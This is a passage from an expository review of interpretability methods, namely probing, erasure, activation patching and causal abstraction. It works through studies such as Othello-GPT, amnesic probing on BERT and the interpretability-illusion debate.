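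Between layers 50 and 65, the accuracy of linear probes dropped to nearly zero, and that of nonlinear probes then rose sharply. Chen and colleagues think the format of the total changed from linear to nonlinear. This seems likely, though a nonlinear probe could also do some of the addition itself if the state still contained the separate numbers. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that the model had discarded the total.

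### Probes for an unknown function

A network might also store some function of a variable, such as its square or its logarithm, that nobody thought to probe for. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) studied this, starting with a very simple task. Each input was a series of pairs (x, y) with y = wx, where w varied between series, and the network had to predict the next y. The researchers trained 25 small transformers of different sizes and looked for w in their hidden states.

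Many functions can be approximated by adding up powers, so they used what they call a Taylor probe, which searches for any function of the form

f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target and learns only how to weight the hidden state. A Taylor probe also learns the coefficients a₁ to aₙ, fitting both sets of weights to maximize the correlation between the two sums.

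The larger networks usually encoded w linearly. Three networks showed signs of encoding its square, and many of the smallest didn't encode it at all. Powers of w above the second added nothing. A network can solve the task without computing w, because the answer for x₂ can be calculated as either (y₁/x₁) × x₂ or y₁ × (x₂/x₁), and only the first produces w.

The square of w is less informative than w because it loses the sign, so it is not just another format for w. The researchers edited hidden states to make the networks behave as if w were 0.5. Where they had found a quadratic encoding, the outputs matched both 0.5 and −0.5. A network that predicts well therefore has to get the sign from somewhere else.

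Kantamneni and colleagues then turned to a mass oscillating on a spring. The network received the position and velocity at regular intervals of length Δt and had to predict the next pair. Three standard numerical methods can do this. Each needs a different function of AΔt, where A is a matrix that describes how position and velocity change. These are the results for a spring without friction:

| Method | Matrix needed | Best linear probe (R²) | Most variance in a state that the matrix explains | Networks that beat guessing after the edit |
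|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | AΔt | 0.66 | 42% | 44% |
| Taylor expansion | (AΔt)³ | 0.67 | 53% | 44% |
| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) | 0.84 | 78% | 72% |

The fourth column comes from a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the matrix. For the last column, the researchers replaced the real hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction and checked whether the network could still do the task.

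All three matrices appear to be encoded in the hidden states, but the study concludes that the networks probably used only the matrix exponential. The researchers built artificial hidden states from that matrix alone, and probes for the other two matrices scored about as well on them as on the real states. This is expected because, without friction, each matrix determines both the spring's frequency and Δt, apart from isolated exceptions. The three matrices therefore carry essentially the same information, so the study's ranking depends on which format is easiest to read linearly and which edits work, not on total information. With friction, none of the matrices explained more than 16% of the variance in the states, so it remains unclear what method the networks use in that case.

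### Parity first, full order later

Some networks compute a simple function of a variable before they compute the variable itself. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow the order of three or five objects through a sequence of 100 rearrangements. Each rearrangement has a parity, which is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes. The parity of the whole sequence is easy to find by counting the odd rearrangements, but the final order of the objects is harder to find because it depends on the order in which the rearrangements happen.

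The researchers worked out what probes should find under four possible procedures:

| Procedure | Orders a probe can read after layer l |
|---|---|
| One rearrangement per layer | Those up to about step l |
| All rearrangements at once | All of them, after a fixed number of layers |
| Combining neighbouring groups | Those up to about step 2ˡ |
| Parity first, then combining groups | Those up to about step 2ˡ, with parity readable everywhere early on |

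The models always learned something resembling one of the last two procedures. When a model combines groups, the hidden state at each step holds the joint effect of the last two rearrangements after one layer, the last four after two layers, and so on. Until those rearrangements reach back to the first one, the hidden state holds a rule for reordering the objects rather than their order at any moment, so a probe for the current order will miss it. Li, Guo and Andreas inferred these intermediate stages from how quickly accuracy rose with depth and from experiments in which they replaced hidden states. They note that the predicted patterns are necessary for each procedure but don't prove that a model uses it.

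In the models that computed parity first, the hidden states still encoded parity once the full order was available. Three objects have six possible orders, and near the last layers the hidden states for these orders formed the corners of a triangular prism. Position along the prism's length gave the parity, and position around the triangle gave which of the three orders with that parity it was. The full order contains log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, of which 1 is for parity and 1.58 are for the choice among three.

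In the other models, probes could read the full order by the end, but could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. The order determines the parity, but these probes were linear, and a linear probe that can read a variable may still fail to read a simple function of it. For example, if the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, alternating between even and odd, a linear probe with six outputs can identify every corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones.

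Training the same model on the same examples in a different order sometimes changed which procedure it learned. A probe's result for one network therefore may not hold for another with the same design, task and accuracy.

### Steps of hidden reasoning

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used its hundreds of probes to find out whether CODI, the model that reasons in hidden vectors, goes through the intermediate results in order. The problems start from s₁ = x₁ and repeat one rule, keeping the remainder on division by 50:

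sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1

With three inputs, the only intermediate result is s₂. Probes read it almost perfectly from all six of CODI's reasoning vectors. They couldn't read x₃ from these vectors, because it reached CODI's answer position by a separate route.

To see whether the model used s₂, the researchers swapped vectors between problems with the same x₃ but a different s₂. Swapping the first reasoning vector gave the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the fifth and zero for the sixth. A variable can therefore stay perfectly decodable even when changing it has almost no effect on the answer. But the swaps left earlier vectors intact, so the model could still use those to answer. When the researchers blocked the answer position's access to every reasoning vector except the fifth, the model was still right 47% of the time, so the later vectors may be usable copies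 that the model rarely needs.

On problems with four or more steps, CODI didn't go through all the intermediate results, and usually only the last one or two were readable. In a five-step example, s₄ appeared in the early vectors and s₅, which is computed from s₄, appeared in the later ones.

The arithmetic helps explain why the early results are missing. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 can leave only five different remainders, so the result reveals little about the original number. Of the 49 multipliers in the task, 29 merge different numbers like this, and the answer often depends only weakly on the early inputs. When the researchers divided by a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merged numbers, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and the late intermediate results were no longer decodable. The model seems to have depended on the multiplications discarding information that it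 couldn't carry through every step.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of choosing the wrong variable comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc captures any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, and the captured discs change colour. A move is legal only if it captures at least one disc.

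Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games couldn't explain this, because another copy, trained without games that began with one of the four opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that began with that move.

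The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, which was only slightly better than they did on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reached 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

To test whether the model used the decoded board state, researchers adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the probe's output for a chosen square changed colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise draw on unedited information. They then compared the edited board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions, counting illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

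The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is a particularly good reply to Goldstein and Levinstein's objection that a probe might compute the board from the history of moves, because no history leads to such a board, yet the model predicted the moves that would be legal on it.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was linear. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right 99.6% of the time, whereas earlier linear probes for black, white and empty on the same model had been right at most 75%.

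The labels swap at every move, even for discs that nobody touches. Write a disc's colour as +1 for black and −1 for white, and the turn as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

ownership = colour × turn, and colour = ownership × turn

If the state holds ownership and turn in separate directions, reading colour requires checking whether two signs match, which a nonlinear probe can do but a linear one can't. That explains all the earlier scores. It also implies that a linear probe for "black" would work if trained only on black's turns, when "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs. On white's turns, the same probe would classify every black disc as white.

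A disc's colour and its ownership carry the same information once you know whose turn it is, so measuring information in bits can't show which one the hidden state represents. Editing a single position can't either, because at any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one player's disc into the other's. Nanda and colleagues made such edits by adding a single vector at each layer and averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the nonlinear method.

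There are better reasons to prefer ownership. One linear readout works for both players' turns. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, also read only from one side's moves and switch sides at each turn. And as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) argues, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. One could still describe the state as representing colour in a format that reverses every turn, but the model would then have to undo the reversal before applying the rules.

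Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model, such as labelling the discs black and white because that seems natural to people watching the board. The first study correctly found that a nonlinear probe could read the colours, but it attributed the failure of linear probes to the model's format, when the failure was partly due to the labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

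Besides the board, linear probes can read from Othello-GPT's hidden states which discs the last move captured, and editing this variable changes the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than probes can read the whole board. It may use a simpler method for crowded boards, though editing the board representation still changed its predicted moves late in the game.

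### The unit as well as the label

Researchers can also probe for the wrong unit. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer that solved 97.5% of puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. But in the middle layers, probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a digit were perfect, as were probes for which digits could still go in a cell.

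The last two sets of probes scored the same, so the researchers compared their geometry. A digit can go in a cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If the model built each cell's vector by adding three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box, then two cells that shared only a row would have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two that shared a row and a box would have 2/3 (parallel vectors score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). The measured averages were 0.33 and 0.65, and cells that shared nothing were close to 0. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of rows, columns and boxes, and builds its information about individual cells from them.

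### Using one probe in two places

Researchers usually train a new probe for each layer or time step, so two high scores don't show that the states hold the variable in the same way. A stricter test is to train a probe in one place and apply it unchanged in another. When it succeeds, the variable probably has the same format in both. A failure has several possible explanations, and more probes help to tell them apart:

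| The old probe, unchanged | A new probe in the new place | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases correctly but draws the line in the wrong place | A linear one works | The same direction, with a different threshold |
| Fails | A linear one works | A different linear format |
| Fails | Only a nonlinear one works | A nonlinear format, or the probe computes the variable |
| Fails | None works | The information has gone, or the probes are inadequate |

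The Sudoku model gives an example of a shifted threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes at the start of a puzzle and applied them as the model filled in the grid. Accuracy fell towards zero, but the AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers, so the probes there still ranked every case correctly. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped tracking the puzzle. Most digits are missing from most rows at the start and present by the end, so the threshold set at the start no longer separated the cases correctly.

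The failure was more serious across layers. Probes from layers 1 to 3 didn't work on any later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. The researchers concluded that this representation first appears at layer 4. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide between early and late layers for a very different variable, how much a model prefers one option to another.

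*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a geometric account of such failures. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes. The direction from the average state for circles to the average state for squares may differ between red and blue shapes. If the two directions point the same way, the probe also works on blue shapes. If they are perpendicular, it does no better than chance, and if they are opposite, it gets nearly everything backwards, as a probe for "black" would on white's turns in Othello.

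A fixed probe's failure is, on its own, weak evidence that the information is gone. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a test in which removing the numbering from a text's sentences cut such a probe's accuracy from at least 20.6% to about 12%, but notes that this drop doesn't show that the states had lost the information.

### Translating between layers

To separate a new format from new content, researchers can fit an affine map between two sets of states. Let h be the state where they trained the probe, and h′ the state in the new place for the same input. They choose a matrix M and a vector c that make Mh′ + c as close as possible to h on many inputs, which requires no labels. Then they apply the old probe, with weights w, to the translated state:

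score = w · (Mh′ + c)

If the old probe works on the translated states, the variable is linearly readable in both places. When researchers fit the map by least squares, the old probe's score on a translated state equals the best linear prediction of its original output from h′. So for a single variable, translating the states achieves no more than training a new linear probe on h′ to predict the old probe's outputs.

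The map is more informative when researchers fit it in both directions. In the addition network, a map from stage 1 to stage 2 can add the digits, and a probe for the sum then works perfectly on the translated states. In the opposite direction, the best linear estimate of the first digit is half the sum, with an R² of 0.5. Stage 2 has lost the information that separated the digits, so it can't be the same content in a new format. The altered stage 2 also keeps the difference between the digits, so maps would fit it perfectly in both directions.

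*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports clear cases of both kinds of failure. When the researchers continued training a language model, its states drifted and their old probes stopped working. An affine map fully restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotating the states recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the space had also stretched or sheared. Under a different training objective, which rewarded states that could be rebuilt from a probe's output, even newly trained probes did badly, although the model predicted text as well as before. The researchers conclude that the information was gone from the states.

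Networks can drift like this without changing what they compute. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. Any invertible matrix G can transform the hidden state if the next layer undoes it:

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x

In simulations of purely linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that a fixed decoder quickly got worse as the hidden states moved among solutions like these, although the networks' output never changed. The study suggests that drift in the brain, where neurons' responses change over time while perception and behaviour stay stable, may work the same way.

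The tuned lens, presented in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), made maps between layers popular. The earlier logit lens often produces nonsense at early layers. The tuned lens improves on it by first passing each layer's state through its own affine map, trained so that the resulting word predictions match the model's final ones. This gives a better idea of the model's eventual output, but Barez and colleagues warn that such maps may hide the intermediate steps.

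### One content per stage, a changing format or several contents

The simplest description is that each stage has its own content. This works best when a step merges distinct values. Nobody can recover w from w², or two digits from their sum, so the later state can't fully represent the earlier variable. The description also fits the models that combined groups of rearrangements, where each layer's content covers a longer stretch of the sequence. But it suggests that each stage's content completely replaces the previous one, which is unusual in transformers because each layer adds to the existing state.

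One could also say that the content stays the same while its format changes. This naturally describes drift during further training, when an affine map restores every probe and the model still performs the same task. It applies less clearly when a network computes a one-to-one function of a variable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could represent distance in a nonlinear format or squared distance in a linear one. Distances are never negative, so each determines the other. If a later step divides by the neuron's value, as in Newton's law, then squared distance describes the neuron's role more directly, just as ownership does for the discs in Othello. Without evidence about later steps, the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary.

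Finally, a state may have several contents at once, and the trained transformers fit this description best. The models that tracked parity kept it in one direction and the rest of the order in others, and Othello-GPT's states hold both the owners of the discs and the latest captures. Different contents can appear, change format or stop mattering at different layers, so a single label for a whole state would hide most of what happens. The drawback is that every variable a probe can read becomes a candidate content again. One such variable is s₂, which a probe reads almost perfectly from CODI's last reasoning vector, even though swapping that vector never gave the other problem's answer.

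## Whether interventions can single out one content

Probing is only observational, so researchers need interventions to test whether later layers use the decoded variable. They can erase the variable, replace a hidden state with one from a run on a different input, or test whether many such replacements have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. Each method can rule out contents that a probe would allow, but often leaves more than one possible.

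### Erasing a variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They began by training a linear probe for a variable such as part of speech. A probe's weights define directions in the space of hidden states, and the researchers removed those directions from every state. For a single direction w of length 1, the operation is

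h ← h − (h · w)w

The first probe can then no longer detect the variable, but a new one might find it in other directions. So they trained another probe on the altered states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing directions can do damage whatever they hold, so as a control Elazar and colleagues removed equally many random ones. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly:

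| Variable | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
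| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six variables, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, since removing random dimensions did much less damage. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves very little.

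The finding about phrases also depends on the task. BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes the prediction easy. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered it to 56.9% and 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to predict the word from its context.

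We can try the same operation on stage 1 of the two-stage addition network with the digits 7 and 8. Removing the first digit's direction leaves (0, 8), and removing the sum's direction leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Both change the output from "yes" to "no". Removing the difference's direction leaves (7.5, 7.5), and the output stays "yes". Over all hundred pairs of digits, accuracy falls to 55% when we remove the first digit's direction or the sum's, and stays at 100% when we remove the difference's. Erasure therefore correctly rules out the difference, but it gives the same result for the first digit and the sum. It is even less informative at stage 2, where there is only one number to remove, so erasing the sum and erasing what remains of the first digit are the same operation.

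### Decodable variables that make little difference

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining two hidden states, one updated more often than the other. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on it while it solved Sudoku. By the last step, the probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether the digit in a cell was repeated in its row, column or box. A Sudoku solver could clearly use this information, but removing the probes' directions changed performance about as little as removing random ones.

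That is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model doesn't use the variable. They removed each direction once, whereas Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until linear probes failed. Probes trained for the same variable from different random starts also had somewhat different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.71. The state has 512 dimensions, so the model may still have been able to read the variable from the remaining ones.

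When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the whole slower state at step 4 with the one from another Sudoku, the share of correct cells fell by 60.6 percentage points, and the answer shifted towards the other puzzle's clues. In mazes, the apparent importance of the faster state depended on the intervention. Setting it to zero at a single step never reduced the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 points, but swapping in the state from another maze reduced it by 43 to 56 points. Perhaps the model recovers more easily from a missing path than from a wrong one. In any case, the network may use information in a state even if it can do without that state for one step.

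In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper mismatch between probe and intervention results in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They took the direction from the average image-token vector to the average text-token vector and removed it while the model read text-only prompts. Removing it at layer 5 cut accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about whether written directions lead back to the starting point, but raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a task about logical expressions. Removing it at any one of layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy on the directions task by at most 6 points, and removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect. Yet probes classified prompts by task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers.

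Perfect decoding is weak evidence here because the two tasks use different words, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They also ran a fairer test within the directions task. Across ten models, probes identified whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The probe on Emu3 reached 90%, but the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it.

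Another possible explanation is that this probe computed the endpoint from the words, much as a probe at stage 1 of the addition network does the addition itself. In eight of the ten models, the probe worked best at the first layer, before the model could have done much to follow the route.

A direction can also have a large causal effect even when a probe decodes the task poorly from it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another of the models, removing the text–image direction at layer 8 had a much larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions. But a probe restricted to that direction identified the task only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. It is also unclear what the direction represents when there are no images. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model builds anything like a mental picture, so they show a strong causal effect without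 assigning the direction a definite content.

### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, combine decoding and intervention in one method. Instead of reading a finished state, they look for the part of a layer that computes the variable:

1. They choose one block of a layer and freeze its weights.
2. They train a mask that switches off some of the block's neurons, so that the remaining ones give similar outputs for inputs with the same value of the variable and different outputs for the rest.
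3. They store one output for each value and classify new inputs by the nearest stored output.
4. They switch off the neurons they found, turn the others back on, and check what happens to the network's answers.

In one experiment, a small transformer learned to compute a² + b modulo 113, which does not require b². Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9%. A circuit that recognised only individual numbers would score about 50%, because two numbers share each square and the classifier has stored an output for only one of them.

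Amnesic probing wrongly suggested that this network used b², because erasing b² lowered accuracy. A linear probe can decode b² from the identity of b, so making b² unreadable requires destroying the input. Circuit probing's own ablation was also misleading, because switching off the supposed circuit for b² ruined the network's answers. Only the failed decoding test showed that this circuit didn't compute b².

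The method was also better at finding which computations two tasks share. Lepori and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that shared one variable and each had another of its own. Switching off the circuit for the shared variable reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks. Switching off the circuit for the second task's own variable reduced accuracy on that task to 4.8% but left accuracy on the first at 48%. Amnesic probing reduced accuracy to below 5% in every case.

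Circuit probing can't distinguish a variable from a one-to-one relabelling of it. The mask's training depends only on which inputs have the same value, and b² and −b² sort the inputs into the same groups. Researchers can use circuit probing only to switch a computation off, not to give a variable a new value, because nobody yet knows how the circuits inside one block combine.

### Moving a state from one run to another

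Replacing a hidden state gives a variable a new value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the standard method, activation patching, with two landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one of its hidden states. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the state in the same place with the saved one. If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state probably carries something the model uses to work out the city.

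In the addition network, we can take the stage 2 state from a run on (7, 8), where it is 15, and move it into a run on (2, 3), where it would have been 5. The output flips from "no" to "yes". This is what we'd expect if stage 2 represents the sum, but other contents predict the same flip:

| Proposed content of stage 2 | Original value | Value moved in | Rule for the output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
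| The sum | 5 | 15 | "Yes" if at least 10 | Flips |
| 18 minus the sum | 13 | 3 | "Yes" if at most 8 | Flips |
| Whether the sum is at least ten | no | yes | Repeat the value | Flips |
| The difference between the digits | −1 | −1 | Any rule | Stays the same |

The result rules out the difference, since both pairs have the same one. It doesn't rule out the first digit if the network gets the second digit by another route, because 7 + 3 is ten. Moving the same state into a run on (1, 1) would settle that. If the state encoded the first digit, the network would output "no", since 7 + 1 is 8, but it outputs "yes".

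As with Harding's tests, no replacement in this network can distinguish the sum from "at least ten", but adding a second output for the sum's last digit would make this possible. Moving the hidden state for a sum of 12 or 15 into the run on (2, 3) gives "yes" on the first output in both cases, but the second output is 2 for 12 and 5 for 15. Together, the two outputs distinguish all nineteen sums.

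Other tasks can separate only some of the values. Suppose a later part of the network adds a third digit from 0 to 9 and outputs whether the total is at least ten. Sums of 3 and 4 can then lead to different outputs, because adding 6 reaches ten only from 4. But sums of 12 and 15 always lead to the same output, because both are already past ten. A network that compares the sum with the sum of another pair of digits would need to distinguish all the values. In a trained network, researchers can't usually add a task without further training, so they have to look for other outputs or later computations that already use the state.

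Relabellings survive all of this. Let s be the sum and f the function that turns it into the network's outputs, however many there are. Let g be any one-to-one relabelling, and say that stage 2 represents g(s). This proposal needs a different rule for what follows, namely "undo g, then apply f". Moving in a state with sum s′ then predicts

f(g⁻¹(g(s′))) = f(s′)

which is the same prediction as before. Adding outputs only makes f longer. The rule for a scrambled relabelling is an ugly lookup table, so one could reject it for its complexity, but "at most 8" is no more complicated than "at least 10".

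### Causal abstraction

Researchers usually want to test a whole algorithm, and causal abstraction gives them a standard for doing so. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and match each variable to part of the network. The algorithm fits if setting one of its variables to a new value always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the matching part of the network.

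A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the method first re-describes each hidden state h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. Some of the numbers in φ(h) are assigned to the variable. To move its value from input A to input B, researchers take those numbers from A and the rest from B, then reverse the map:

h′ = φ⁻¹(variable's numbers from φ(h_A), remaining numbers from φ(h_B))

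Researchers run the rest of the network from h′ and compare its output with what the algorithm would give. The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy. In distributed alignment search, a widely used version, φ is a rotation that gradient descent adjusts to maximize matches.

Stage 1 of the addition network shows how much this can settle. Take (9, 1) as input A and (2, 3) as input B, and test three algorithms:

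- The first holds the two digits and adds them. Moving the first digit gives 9 + 3 = 12, so it predicts "yes". The network agrees, with no rotation needed.
- The second holds the sum and the difference, and uses only the sum. Moving the sum gives 10, so it predicts "yes". A rotation by 45 degrees puts the sum and the difference on separate axes, and the network agrees again.
- The third holds the difference d and the second digit b, and checks whether d + 2b is at least ten. Moving the difference gives 8 + 6 = 14, so it predicts "yes". With the difference on its own axis, a rotation leaves the sum at 5, and the network says "no".

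The first two algorithms match the network on every possible replacement, so the test doesn't distinguish between the digits and the sum. No rotation makes the third algorithm fit perfectly, because the directions for d and b aren't at right angles. But if φ can be any invertible linear map, d and b can each have their own axis, and the third algorithm fits perfectly too. So which contents pass depends on the kind of linear map allowed.

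### Maps that fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
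- Every layer keeps all the inputs distinct.
- At every layer, each output can be produced by some hidden state.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a hidden state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can look up the value that any variable would have for that input. The map can also be chosen so that each mixture of two states turns back into a hidden state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to describe.

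The experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name. They tried to align it with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models that had random weights. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly before training and at every stage of it.

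The theorem doesn't cover the addition network, because stage 2 merges inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that stage 2 holds the first digit and the second arrives by another route. The pairs (7, 8) and (6, 9) produce the same state at stage 2. Under this hypothesis, moving that state into the run on (2, 3) should give "yes" if it came from (7, 8), since 7 + 3 is 10, and "no" if it came from (6, 9), since 6 + 3 is 9. The same state can't give both answers. Discarding information therefore rules out some algorithms, however flexible the map is. This argument mostly doesn't apply to language models, because different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state.

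### When a successful replacement misleads

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov and colleagues showed that moving a single direction between runs can change the output as intended even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. This happens when the direction v combines two others:

v = (v₁ + v₂) / √2

The first direction, v₁, differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second, v₂, can change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Suppose the inputs differ by δ along v₁. Copying the value along v from one run to the other then adds δ/2 along both v₁ and v₂, and the change along v₂ alters the output. The replacement therefore uses a difference that normally has no effect to activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

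Makelov and colleagues give the example of a toy network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. If x is 1, the state is (1, 0, 1). Replacing this state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a run where x is 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although the output ignores the first unit and the second is always zero in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They report similar cases in GPT-2, including a direction that seemed to hold the order of two names, in a layer that contributed very little to the task according to earlier work.

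Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checking whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries x. The replacement's effect fell to 20%, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so this sound direction also counts as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

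This objection depends on whether what is left of the direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does this, and they expect it to make matters worse. In the toy network, rescaling makes the output 5 for the third unit, so the sound direction passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. The toy network therefore shows only that the test can't distinguish the two directions when there is a single output, not that it rejects sound directions.

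Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. For directions in the disputed type of layer, the replacement made the model give the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the scores of the two names moved, which can detect an effect too small to change the answer. Both groups may be right about their own measure, but few people would accept a 4.2% success rate as evidence that a layer holds the order of the names.

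In the toy example, the first and third units both carry x, so the dispute is about which unit the network uses, the vehicle, more than about the content. The dispute becomes one about content when the ignored direction carries a variable the network doesn't use anywhere, because a replacement could then make that variable look like part of the computation. Makelov and colleagues recommend finding further evidence about the mechanism, and give an example in which earlier work on the circuit helped them find a direction that held up.

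### Limits on the map

The usual answer to the theorem is to keep φ linear, so that an algorithm can again fail the test. This is not only for convenience, since later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the state. The Pythia experiments also support the restriction. In the largest model, a linear map fitted the algorithm badly at first and came close to a perfect fit only by the end of training, improving roughly in step with the model's performance.

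But limiting the test to linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, and the test can't confirm that. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such a variable. Sutter and colleagues point out this circularity. They add that their linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so even a linear map may learn some of the task. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether arbitrary linear maps from brain to model are too permissive or too strict.

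Requiring the map to work on new inputs is a better limit in one way, because it doesn't assume a format, so researchers could still accept a nonlinear map that passed. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear map on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training, it did badly, which suggests that it had memorised names. Working on new inputs isn't enough by itself, since the maps in their main experiments also worked on new examples, just not on new names. Researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be.

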